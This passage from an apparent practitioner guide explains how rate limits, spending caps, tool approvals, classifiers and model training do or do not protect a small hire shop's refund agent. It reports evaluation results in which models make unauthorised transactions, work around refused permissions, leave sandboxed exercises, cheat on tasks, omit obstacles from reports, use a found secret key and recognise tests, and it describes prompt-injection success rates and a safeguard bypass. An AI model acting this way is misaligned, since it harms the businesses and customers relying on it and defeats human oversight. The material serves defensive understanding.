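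A per-minute limit can be enforced over shorter periods. Anthropic's *Rate limits* gives the example of 60 requests a minute, which the company might enforce as one a second, so ten requests sent at once could trigger an error. OpenAI's *Rate limits* describes a separate check on traffic that grows too quickly, even when the total stays within the limit. Its rule of thumb for avoiding that check applies to customers already sending a million input tokens a minute, far more than the hire shop would send.

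A usage tier sets both limits and usually a cap on monthly spending. These were the published figures for the lowest standard paid tiers in the second half of 2026:

| | Anthropic, Start | OpenAI, Build | Google, Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a customer gets it | Automatic | $5 in credit purchases | A linked billing account |
| Requests per minute | 4,000 for Claude Opus 5.5 | 5,000 for GPT-6 Astra | Shown in the customer's account |
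| Tokens per minute | 2 million in, 400,000 out | 1 million | Shown in the customer's account |
| Spending cap | $500 a month | $500 a month | $250 a month; also $10 in any ten minutes for some accounts |

Anthropic may start a new customer on a lower Evaluation tier until the account has some history, to guard against fraud and abuse. It doesn't publish standard figures for that tier.

Customers get higher limits mostly by using the service and paying for it. OpenAI raises the monthly cap to $5,000 once a customer has bought $100 of credit in total, and to $200,000 after $500. Google raises its cap to $2,000 after $100 of payments and three days. Anthropic bases increases on usage history and account standing, and customers can't buy a higher tier with a deposit, according to *How can I get higher rate limits on the Claude API?* None of these increases requires an operator to show that anyone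 has tested its agent.

### The hire shop's 2,000 calls a day

The floor-sander refund took five requests to the model, and some emails need more. If the agent makes ten requests for each of its 200 daily emails, it makes 2,000 requests a day.

A limit of 50 calls a minute, far below any figure in the table, would allow 72,000 calls a day, or 36 times what the shop needs. At Anthropic's limit of 4,000 a minute, the shop could make a full day's calls in thirty seconds.

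The token and spending limits are tighter. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, a call that sends the model 3,000 tokens and gets 200 back costs 3 cents for the input and 1 cent for the output, ignoring the discount for text that repeats from one call to the next.

Now suppose a fault sends the agent through the shop's past bookings, refunding £80 on each, and every refund takes ten calls. On OpenAI's Build tier:

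- The request limit of 5,000 a minute would allow 500 wrong refunds a minute.
- The token limit of 1 million a minute would allow about 310 calls, or 31 wrong refunds a minute.
- The spending cap of $500 would allow 12,500 calls in total, or 1,250 wrong refunds.

If the agent ran as fast as the token limit allowed, it could issue all 1,250 in about forty minutes. They would cost the shop £100,000, unless its balance with the payment company ran out first.

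The shop may not stay on that tier. Its normal traffic would cost $80 a day at these prices, so it would have bought $100 of credit by the second day and moved up to a cap of $5,000 a month. It would need the higher cap, because $500 covers less than a week of ordinary work. Under that cap, the same fault could cause 12,500 wrong refunds. A cheaper model would reduce the shop's bill but allow more refunds under the same cap.

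Google's limit of $10 in any ten minutes would slow this fault more. It allows 250 calls at the same 4 cents each, or 25 wrong refunds, every ten minutes. The monthly cap of $250 would end the run after 625 refunds and a little over four hours, so the whole run could still happen overnight.

A more likely fault would not raise traffic. If the agent misread the refund rules and paid £80 to every customer who wrote in, it would give away £16,000 in a day while making its usual 2,000 calls.

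A limit on volume also can't prevent a single destructive call, because no usable limit is low enough to block the first request. When the agent left the booking number blank and deleted every booking, the deletion took one request and cost about 4 cents. The limits apply only to calls to the model, so if the code behind a refund tool contains a loop, one answer from the model could set off a thousand payments.

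### What volume limits restrain

The limits work best against runaway loops. Suppose the agent starts looking up a booking that doesn't exist at 11 p.m. and repeats the lookup every two seconds. At 4 cents a call, it would reach a $500 cap just before 6 a.m., or earlier if the conversation grows and each call becomes more expensive. The shop would lose $500, but without the cap the loop would continue until somebody noticed. An instruction hidden in an email can't lift the cap, because the provider enforces it outside both the model and the harness.

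Limits also make bulk spam slower and more expensive. At 4 cents per message, $500 buys 12,500 individually written messages. But a spammer could pay for one message and send it to a million people from another server, and the provider would see only one request. OpenAI therefore advises operators to set limits for each of their own users and to be careful about offering bulk features or automated posting to social media. The cap also limits how much a thief can spend with a stolen API key.

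An operator can set a lower spending limit than the provider's, but at OpenAI this is easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Spend limits* distinguishes a spend alert, which sends a notification while traffic continues, from a hard limit, which makes further requests fail. The owner has to turn on the hard limit, and spending can slightly exceed it before requests start to fail.

Anthropic lets customers cap their monthly spending and divide an account into workspaces, which can have their own limits on requests, tokens and spending. The default workspace can't have its own spending limit, so a customer that never created another would have to rely on the account-wide cap.

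Google offers a monthly spending cap for each project. Its billing data can lag by around ten minutes, and it warns that agent sessions may run past the cap. Customers who prepay can set their account to buy more credit automatically when their balance runs low. If an account is more than three days old and its owner has neither limited these automatic payments nor capped the project, a runaway loop could push total payments past $100, which would raise the limit on its own usage.

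Reaching a limit can itself cause an accident. The agent might refund the £80 and then hit the monthly cap before it marks the booking as refunded or writes to the customer. Anthropic then pauses access until the first of the next month, unless the customer gets a higher limit sooner. If the harness later reprocesses the email from the start, the model may find the booking not marked as refunded and issue a second refund. At OpenAI, a harness that immediately resends failed requests makes the problem worse, because those requests also count towards the per-minute limit.

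### Where each tool runs

A rate limit applies equally to a harmless lookup and a mass deletion, but a restriction on tools can allow the lookup and block the deletion. How much the provider can restrict a tool depends on where it runs.

OpenAI provides a hosted shell, which runs commands, and a code interpreter, which runs short programs, for use with GPT-6 Astra. Both work in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that OpenAI hosts, so the operator does not have to build one. If the model writes a command that deletes every file, the command deletes the files in the sandbox, not those on the operator's computers.

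A sandbox with internet access can still leak data. For example, an instruction planted in a document could lead the agent to send customer records to a stranger. A network allowlist reduces this risk by limiting which addresses the sandbox can contact, but data can still leak if one of those addresses accepts uploads. And if the operator puts its database password in the sandbox and allows a connection to the database, the sandbox won't stop the agent from deleting bookings.

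In computer use, the model receives screenshots and responds with clicks and keystrokes. The operator's software usually carries these out in a browser or desktop that the operator runs. When OpenAI first offered computer use through its API in 2025, its safety checks could flag sensitive websites or suspicious instructions on a page. The operator's software had to acknowledge each warning before the model would continue, but an operator could write software that acknowledged every warning automatically.

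The model can also use connected tools on somebody else's server, such as a calendar or a file store. Many of these use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside services. OpenAI can hold a call to a connected tool until it receives approval.

The operator's own functions are tools that the operator defines and runs in its harness. All four of the hire shop's tools are of this type, so the provider could hold back a refund only by stopping the model's answer.

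| Tool | Protection | On by default? | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted shell or code interpreter | Separation from the operator's computers | Yes, as part of the tool | Provider |
| Hosted tool with internet access | Network allowlist | Depends on the tool and account settings | Provider, using the operator's list |
| Computer use | Safety checks on risky steps | Varies by provider and model | Provider raises the warning; the harness has to act on it |
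| Computer use | Separate browser, limited login | No, optional | Operator |
| Connected tool | Approval before a call | On when OpenAI introduced it in 2025; the operator can turn it off | Provider holds the call; the operator decides who answers |
| Operator's own function | Ceilings, approval, restricted credentials | No, absent until the operator builds them | Operator |

The protections a provider can enforce therefore do little for the hire shop. The shop might add up an invoice safely enough in a hosted code interpreter, but then issue the refund and edit the database through functions whose only protections are the ones the shop wrote.

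### How approval settings work

Suppose the shop keeps its delivery calendar with an outside company and connects it through MCP with approval turned on. When the model decides to move a delivery, OpenAI's API sends the harness an approval request with the name of the tool and the details of the change. The harness shows this to the owner, who accepts or refuses. The API contacts the calendar to make the change only after the harness sends back an acceptance.

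This is a real barrier because the model can't make the call without an answer from outside. But OpenAI receives only the answer, which could come from either the owner or a line of code.

OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* advises developers to keep approvals on for connected tools, so that end users can confirm every operation, including those that only read data. This suits an assistant whose user is present. But at the hire shop, the end user is the customer asking for a refund, and she shouldn't be the one to approve it.

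The owner would have to approve each tool call personally, which would mean 800 decisions a day if every email involved four calls. Overnight, the agent would stop at the first lookup and wait until morning.

The harness has to hold calls to the shop's own functions until a person approves them. OpenAI's Agent Builder, a visual tool for assembling agents, includes a human-approval step that a developer can place before an action. An operator who writes the harness from scratch has to write that step too. If the shop only tells the model to ask before refunding more than £100, it has a confirmation policy, which works only when the model follows it.

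OpenAI uses a wrong refund as an example of what can happen when a model misunderstands its task. It mainly recommends giving the model clearer instructions, with examples of difficult cases. This should make wrong refunds rarer, but it doesn't limit their size. A £100 limit in the refund tool's code would hold however badly the model misread an email, and a developer might be able to add it in a few minutes.

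OpenAI also recommends using fixed choices and required fields, instead of free text, to pass information between an agent's steps. The same approach would help the shop. If its deletion tool had required exactly one valid booking number, the blank could not have emptied the database. The agent could still delete the wrong booking, since a valid number may belong to somebody else. OpenAI acknowledges that agents can make mistakes or be tricked even with all of its recommended measures in place.

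### Finished products and the bare API

Providers have more control over agents they build themselves. For example, OpenAI writes the harness for its coding agent Codex, so it can make the agent pause and ask the user a question without relying on another developer.

When OpenAI's automatic monitoring flags a suspected unauthorised action by an Astra model, OpenAI stops the task if it is running on the API. In ChatGPT or Codex, the user may get a chance to review the action and let the task continue.

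When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also left the model off for enterprise accounts on its finished products until an administrator enabled it. In a five-person hire shop, that administrator would probably be the person who wrote the agent.

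## How reliably models hold back from harmful actions

An instruction to ask before refunding more than £100 protects the hire shop only if the model follows it. Providers train their models to keep to such limits and to recognise some unwritten ones. This training makes bad actions rarer but doesn't rule them out, and how often they happen depends heavily on which model the shop uses.

### How providers train restraint

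OpenAI and Anthropic each start from a written description of how their models should behave. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which since 2025 has required models working as agents to keep to an agreed scope, including which goals they may pursue, what side effects they may cause and when they must stop for approval. Anthropic's is a constitution that explains how Claude should act and why. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before destructive actions, because pausing for a person's confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay at that point.

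The provider then has to train the model to follow the document. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI trained Astra on a large and varied set of examples of how the Spec applies in real situations. It also taught the model to handle particular difficulties, such as judging what common sense requires of an agent and spotting prompt injections. During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions found in these attempts.

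Training can also make models less likely to hold back. A model rewarded for finishing tasks learns to persist, so it may look for a way around a refused permission. OpenAI attributes most misbehaviour in coding to eagerness to finish the task, combined with treating anything not clearly forbidden as allowed.

### Refusing a request and pausing during a task

If the shop's owner asks for fake invoices, the model should refuse the whole job. Models have become good at refusing harmful requests in the fields that worry providers most. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra responded safely to 99.8% of severe biology requests, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from the previous generation. Astra wrongly refused about 2% of harmless biology requests.

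Refusing requests does little to prevent harm from a refund agent, because a customer who wants her £80 back is making a legitimate request. The harm would come from a step in handling it, such as paying the wrong customer or the wrong amount. The agent has to recognize that this step is risky, or outside what the shop allowed, and stop before taking it.

When a model pauses to ask for approval, somebody also has to answer. The hire shop's loop ends when the model gives an answer with no tool call, so a question such as "This is above the limit, shall I go ahead?" would end it too. A simple harness might then leave the question in a log until morning, or, worse, email it to the customer instead of the shop's staff, and the customer would presumably say yes.

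The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity exercises. Astra often asked for permission before certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some cases, its reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

### OpenAI's workplace tests

OpenAI tested how well models hold back during legitimate work by placing them in realistic applications for messaging, email, web browsing, project management and sales. It designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI then counted how often each model caused an unintended outcome, first without a confirmation policy and then with one.

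Each cell of this table gives the rate without the policy, then the rate with it. Luna is the cheapest model in the GPT-5.6 family.

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 19.7% → 7.2% | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 33.5% → 5.3% | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Sending data out | 15.4% → 8.5% | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
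| Unauthorised message to an outsider | 15.6% → 7.3% | 12.9% → 8.4% | 1.7% → 1.4% |
| Weakening security | 7.3% → 2.1% | 8.1% → 1.9% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Destructive action | 2.4% → 0.0% | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Disrupting a service | 0.6% → 0.6% | 0.8% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 0.3% |
| Circumventing restrictions | 0.4% → 0.0% | 0.4% → 0.2% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

For an agent that handles money, the second row is more informative than the first. Without a policy, GPT-5.6 Sol made unauthorised transactions at twice its overall rate of misaligned outcomes. The rate for one type of outcome can exceed the overall rate presumably because OpenAI measured each type only on tasks where it could occur.

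The policy made a large difference to the older models and a small one to Astra, which OpenAI had already trained to be careful with consequential actions. Astra sent data out slightly more often with the policy than without it, but this may be due to chance, since OpenAI gives neither the number of tasks nor a margin of error.

The zeros for destructive actions are encouraging, but the blank booking number would still have caused the shop to lose its bookings, because training can't make a model hold back from a deletion when it fails to detect that its action will delete something.

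### Whether API customers get the confirmation policy

An agent that an operator builds on the bare API almost certainly doesn't come with a confirmation policy, though OpenAI could give that impression by labeling the results obtained with the policy "default for users". The policy consists of instructions to the deployed agent, and on the bare API the operator writes those. OpenAI lists confirmation policies among the safeguards in ChatGPT Work and Codex, its own finished products.

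OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, advises those who build their own harness to design a confirmation policy as part of the product, and supplies text they can adapt. This suggests that the API doesn't already add a policy. OpenAI doesn't say so outright, but an operator should assume it. Until the hire shop writes its own policy, the figures that apply to it are 3.4% for Astra and 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

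The idea goes back to an early OpenAI agent that happened to be called Operator. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes how the company sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse them, with buying the wrong pair of shoes as an example. The developer guide has a more detailed version:

- The user must take over for the final step of a password change, or to get past a browser's safety warning.
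- The agent must ask immediately before it deletes data, confirms a financial transaction or sends a message on the user's behalf.
- Permission in the original request is enough for logging in to a site the user named, or for uploading and moving files.

The hire shop can't use this policy unchanged. Refunds and replies to customers always need a fresh confirmation, so the agent would do almost nothing overnight. The owner could give advance approval for refunds of up to £100 and replies about existing bookings, and keep the rule about deletions. But OpenAI didn't test that looser policy, so its 3.0% figure for Astra doesn't apply to the shop.

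The guide also treats emails as outside content that can never give permission. But if the harness passes a customer's email to the model as though it were an instruction from the user, the model may reasonably treat the customer as someone entitled to give orders. The shop therefore has to mark the email as something to read and answer.

A later version of the guide tells developers to apply these controls in their own software as well as in the model's instructions. In one of OpenAI's sample programs, an agent fills in a visitor badge for someone called Mira, and the code rejects any other name the model enters.

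An operator can also weaken the model's restraint. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, Astra is more likely than earlier models to stop and ask a question, and some developers will find this annoying. OpenAI offers prompts that make it pause less. One tells the model that it doesn't need permission for reversible tasks, or for anything "strongly implied from the task instruction". This is sensible for a programmer who can undo a change, but a refund agent might wrongly infer from an angry email that it has permission to act. The workplace tests didn't include prompts of this kind, so an operator who adds one can't rely on the published rates.

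### Warnings and ways around them

Agents also meet limits set by the software around them. OpenAI tested whether models respect these limits by starting them in the middle of a professional task, just after they had hit a barrier such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to do the task instead in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%.

OpenAI built this test after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have been trained on it. Most of the situations had low stakes, and OpenAI switched off other controls that might have stopped a workaround. Still, 19% is a lot for an operator who relies on an error message to stop the agent. Suppose the shop's refund tool rejects a £180 refund because its ceiling is £100. If the agent then sends two refunds of £90, it breaks no rule in the code. To prevent this, the ceiling has to apply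 to each booking as well as to each call.

Models did better when someone stated the limit explicitly. Codex has an optional check in which a second model can block a risky command and tell the agent not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around such a block in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating nearly the same command, and Astra never did.

AISI found a similar pattern in its simulated exercises. When the instructions didn't mention whether the internet was off limits, Astra went outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, sometimes by trying to slip malicious code into other people's software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it went outside in 2 of 500. The shop can easily apply this lesson to its error messages. "Refused: the limit is £100 per booking. Do not retry or split the refund" should work better than "Error 403".

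### Instructions hidden in an email

Anyone who knows the hire shop's address can write to its agent, so attempting a prompt injection takes no technical access. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.79% of instructions hidden in outside content, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. But OpenAI trains Astra against the same kind of automated attacker, so attacks by outsiders are a better test of its resistance.

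Gray Swan, an AI security company, supplied 1,810 attacks designed to make agents steal or destroy data, compromise systems or move money. It estimated that the chance of at least one attack succeeding within 15 attempts, averaged over attackers' goals, was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra with its safeguards on.

Fifteen attempts are only fifteen emails, which are free to send and would hardly stand out among the 200 the shop receives each day. Someone who finds a wording that works can also use it again the next night. Success rates may also vary widely around the 8.5% average, so the odds of getting a refund out of this particular agent could be well above or below it.

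### Gray Swan's tracker

The OpenAI figures mostly compare OpenAI's models with one another. In December 2026 Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models from many companies on 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, where a model finds a way to pass a check without doing the task. At the hire shop, an agent that had to clear the inbox by morning might mark emails as answered without answering them.

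GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives much higher rates for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and xAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%).

Gray Swan argues that the cheating rate should be very close to zero, because agents have many chances to cheat each day and even a low rate adds up to many incidents. That is hard to dispute. Gray Swan also thinks that cheating on small tasks is a sign of worse behaviour when more is at stake. This is plausible, but the tracker's rates don't establish it.

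Models rank differently on different tests, so an operator can't pick a safe model from the results of one test. Two Google models did best on prompt injection. Within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Models whose weights anyone can download did much worse. The rate for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A good injection score matters most for an agent that reads strangers' emails, while an agent that works through a long list unsupervised also needs a low cheating rate.

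Gray Swan funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models did badly on cheating and injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased the results in Nvidia's favor.

Direct comparisons between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on workplace accidents are harder to find. On an internal OpenAI benchmark of difficult business situations, Astra's rate of unintended outcomes was 89% below that of GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% below that of Claude Fable 5.1, which implies that Fable 5.1's rate was a little under half of Sol's. But OpenAI designed the test, used it during Astra's training and published the result in a sales announcement.

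### What an agent reports afterwards

An owner who reads the agent's summary afterward also depends on the model to report what went wrong. OpenAI tested this by giving models a task that needed a search tool and making the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol was ten times as likely as Astra not to mention the problem. In coding tasks chosen to elicit dishonesty, it misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra.

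The next release reversed some of this progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. In an overview quoted in thezvi's commentary on the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that both models were similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. For the shop, such an obstacle might be a refund that the payment company refused.

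Asking an agent about its own behavior doesn't reliably reveal harmful actions. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating when asked, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Some of them may have misunderstood the rules. The agent's owner would do better to check a record of what it did, such as a bank statement.

### Older and cheaper models

A small business has good reasons to avoid the most expensive model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, a fifth less than GPT-6 Astra. At those prices, the hire shop's 2,000 calls would cost about $64 a day. On one coding benchmark, GPT-6.2 Sol scores within half a point of Astra at about a fifth of the cost. If the same cost ratio held for answering customers, the shop would save about $51 a day by choosing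 Sol. That is less than one wrong £80 refund, but the shop would save it every day.

OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, so the cheaper model may not be much less careful in this case. A model's age seems to matter more than its price, since an operator that still runs its agent on GPT-5.6 Sol has a model that produces misaligned outcomes at more than five times the rate of GPT-6 Astra when neither has a confirmation policy.

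Within one generation, more expensive models don't always show more restraint either. OpenAI let agents find a simulated message board that urged them to do things such as disclose private information. In runs where the agent found the board, GPT-5.6 Sol followed the board's instructions 52% of the time, GPT-6 Sol 11%, and GPT-6 Astra and the much cheaper GPT-6 Luna never did. On the warnings test, GPT-6 Luna improved on its GPT-5.6 counterpart by far more than GPT-6 Sol improved on its own. OpenAI's published alignment results for GPT-6 Sol and Luna don't include the workplace tests, so an operator choosing either model has no direct figure for unauthorised transactions.

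Newer models aren't always more restrained. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

OpenAI found a larger problem before release. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and failed to report accurately what it had done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model had also become less "lazy" about difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Operators benefit when a provider holds back such a model, but they have no say in the standard the provider applies.

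### Two hard emails a day

Suppose that two of the hire shop's 200 daily emails are as hard as OpenAI's workplace tests, and that the other 198 cause no trouble. One of the two might come from a customer who shares a name with another customer, and the other might ask for a refund on a booking that somebody has already changed twice. With GPT-5.6 Sol and a confirmation policy, the expected number of bad outcomes is 2 × 0.08 = 0.16 a day, or about one every six days. With Astra, it is 2 × 0.03 = 0.06 a day, or about one every 17 days.

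| Average time between bad outcomes | No confirmation policy | With OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 days | 7 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.7 days | 6 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 days | 17 days |

Even with Astra and the policy, the chance of going 30 days without a bad outcome is only about 16%, assuming each email's outcome is independent of the others. Writing a policy more than halves the number of accidents with the older models but adds little for a shop that already uses Astra. Most of that shop's remaining protection has to come from limits in the code and from being able to reverse mistakes.

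The result depends almost entirely on the invented figure of two hard emails. If the shop gets one hard email every ten days, a bad outcome happens about every four months with GPT-5.6 Sol and every eleven months with Astra. The owner could get a better figure by reading a few hundred old emails and counting the hard ones.

### Why test rates differ from real ones

OpenAI wrote its workplace tasks to produce mistakes, because no one can tell which model is more careful from a test that every model passes. The failure rates are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are poor predictors of how often a model will fail in ordinary work. For example, a model that fails 3.0% of these tasks won't necessarily mishandle 3% of ordinary emails.

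To test the models on something closer to ordinary work, OpenAI had them redo the final stretch of 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with another model simulating the tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, meaning actions a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, in 34 of Astra's attempts (about one in 1,600) and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's (about one in 740).

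In one flagged case, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages, though the user had only asked it to investigate duplicate notifications. A similar case at the shop would be an agent that finds the payment key while looking into a failed refund.

Even rates this low can matter when an agent handles many tasks. If Astra's rate applied to each of the shop's 200 emails, a serious incident would occur about every eight days. But OpenAI warns against using the figures as a direct measure of safety outside the company, and programmers' tasks have little in common with complaints about floor sanders. An agent that can only look up bookings and issue refunds also has far fewer ways to overreach than one with a programmer's access.

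All of these results are weakened by the possibility that a model recognises it is being tested. It may then behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it assumes nothing real is at stake. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra's written reasoning showed signs of this awareness 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is somewhat reassuring, but it excludes only the cases where the awareness appeared in a model's written reasoning.

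Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found this awareness far more common. At the highest reasoning setting, it was explicit in 50.6% of Astra's samples. Apollo had only three days to test Astra and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The large gaps between old and new models probably reflect a real improvement, since they appear across many tests, some of which OpenAI built after training. But its size is uncertain, because the models with the lowest rates of harmful actions are also the most likely to recognise a test. GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Thezvi expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and interprets GPT-6.2 Astra's similar scores as a decline.

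## Detecting and stopping deliberate misuse

For the requests that worry them most, providers supplement the model's refusals with separate classifiers, which can block a request within seconds. They also search stored traffic for customers who keep making such requests.

Suppose somebody emails the hire shop to ask about pressure washers and, in the same email, tells the agent to write a program for breaking into a rival shop's booking system. The harness sends the whole email to the provider, as it would any other.

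### How a classifier stops a request

According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), the company's classifiers are Claude models given special instructions or extra training. Several classifiers can run at once, each checking for a different kind of harm. If one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer the model's answer, or stop the model from answering.

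Classifiers miss some harmful requests, and people can trick them with unusual wording. Anthropic therefore sets them to also block some requests that are probably harmless. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this a safety margin. A request that narrowly avoids being blocked then tends to produce something of little use to an attacker.

Safeguards that err on the side of blocking also burden honest users. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

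If a classifier stops the midnight email, the harness doesn't receive an error. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the API returns a normal, successful response, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. The response usually names one of five categories:

| Category | What it covers | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | Malware, developing exploits | No |
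| Biology | Dangerous laboratory methods and other biological harm | Yes |
| Frontier LLM | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| Reasoning extraction | Asking the model to reproduce its internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
| General harms | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

Anthropic charges for refusals in the three categories where it measures few false alarms, so that trying thousands of wordings costs money. Every refusal also counts towards the customer's rate limit.

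The reasoning category can block requests from a careful operator. If the shop's owner adds a field to the refund tool for the model's full reasoning so they can check it in the morning, the API may refuse the request. Anthropic recommends no fallback for this category, so the owner would have to change the tool. A field for a short explanation of each refund should be fine.

The model can also decline in its own words, without a classifier being triggered. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, that refusal arrives as ordinary text, so a harness that checks only the stop reason would treat it as a finished reply and might email it to the customer.

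OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* describes extra automated checks that OpenAI runs on some requests in those two fields. A check can delay the answer, and OpenAI may then withhold it. On models with advanced cyber capabilities, the API can return a "cyber_policy" error. If OpenAI has agreed not to store a customer's data, the error sometimes arrives partway through an answer. An operator that switches providers therefore has to rewrite the code that handles blocked requests.

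### Letting another model take over

An operator can set Anthropic's API to retry a refused request on another Claude model. In the default setting, Anthropic chooses the fallback model by category. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with its safeguards on, Opus 4.8 completed most of the blocked cybersecurity tasks and Opus 5 the biology ones. Falling back to a less capable model reduces the help an attacker gets and still gives honest customers an answer.

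The response identifies the model that produced it and marks any point where it switches from one model to another. For about an hour, later requests in the same conversation usually go straight to the fallback model, which avoids the cost of another attempt that would probably fail.

The retry covers only refusals by classifiers, so an overloaded server still produces an error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the harness gets the original refusal. Anthropic also warns that the setting doesn't carry over to model calls inside a tool. An agent that delegates work to other agents needs a fallback for each one.

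Switching models matters more for an agent than for a chatbot. An owner who tested the refund agent on Fable 5.1 may not know how Opus 4.8 treats two customers with the same name, and models differ widely in how often they make unauthorised transactions. Anthropic lets operators name up to three fallback models, so the shop could choose one it has tested. It could also leave the fallback off and hold refused emails for the owner, which is probably better for an agent that pays out money.

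### A refusal halfway through a refund

Suppose the customer who wants £80 back for the floor sander has pasted a long block of computer code into her email by mistake. The agent looks up her booking and issues the refund, but on the third request a classifier stops the model as it begins to answer. This can happen late in a job because classifiers check the model's output as well as the incoming text.

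A refusal stops the model, but it doesn't undo what the harness has already done. The £80 has gone, the booking isn't yet marked as refunded, and the customer has had no reply.

A simple harness might not detect the refusal. The partial answer contains no complete tool call, so the loop ends as it would after a finished job, and an alarm that responds only to errors doesn't go off because the API reported success. Anthropic also offers managed agents, for which it runs the loop itself. After a refusal, the session goes idle, and the reason for stopping can be the same as after a normal finish, so the developer has to check a separate field to tell the two apart.

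Sending the same request again usually brings another refusal. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal, or to clear the conversation. But clearing it also removes the model's record of the £80 refund, so starting the email again could result in a second payment, as it could when a spending cap interrupts the job.

A fallback model can complete the task, but it adds another risk of duplicate payment. When a response is streamed, the harness may receive a tool call from the first model before the classifier interrupts the response. The fallback model receives only the text of that partial response, and Anthropic tells developers to drop any unfinished calls to their own tools from before the handover. If the harness ran a refund call as soon as it arrived, that call won't be in the fallback model's input, and the model may request the refund again.

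The shop can prevent this by waiting for the whole response before running any tool. It also needs to record completed refunds outside the conversation and use a refund tool that rejects a second payment on the same booking. An alert for every refusal would let the owner find the customer's unanswered email in the morning.

### Fable 5's hidden restriction

Anthropic didn't originally make all of its interventions visible. When it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the cybersecurity and biology safeguards openly passed flagged requests to a weaker model. Another safeguard, against using Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models, made the model's answers less effective without notifying the user, as Fortune (2026) reported from the model's system card. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

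Hiding a restriction makes it harder to evade, because users who don't know they have triggered it have no reason to reword their request. But honest developers also can't tell whether a poor answer comes from their own instructions, the model's limits or a deliberate intervention. An operator testing an agent could spend days revising instructions that aren't causing the problem.

Anthropic changed course the day after the release. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Fortune. The company also told Fortune that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 from that week, and that the API would return a reason.

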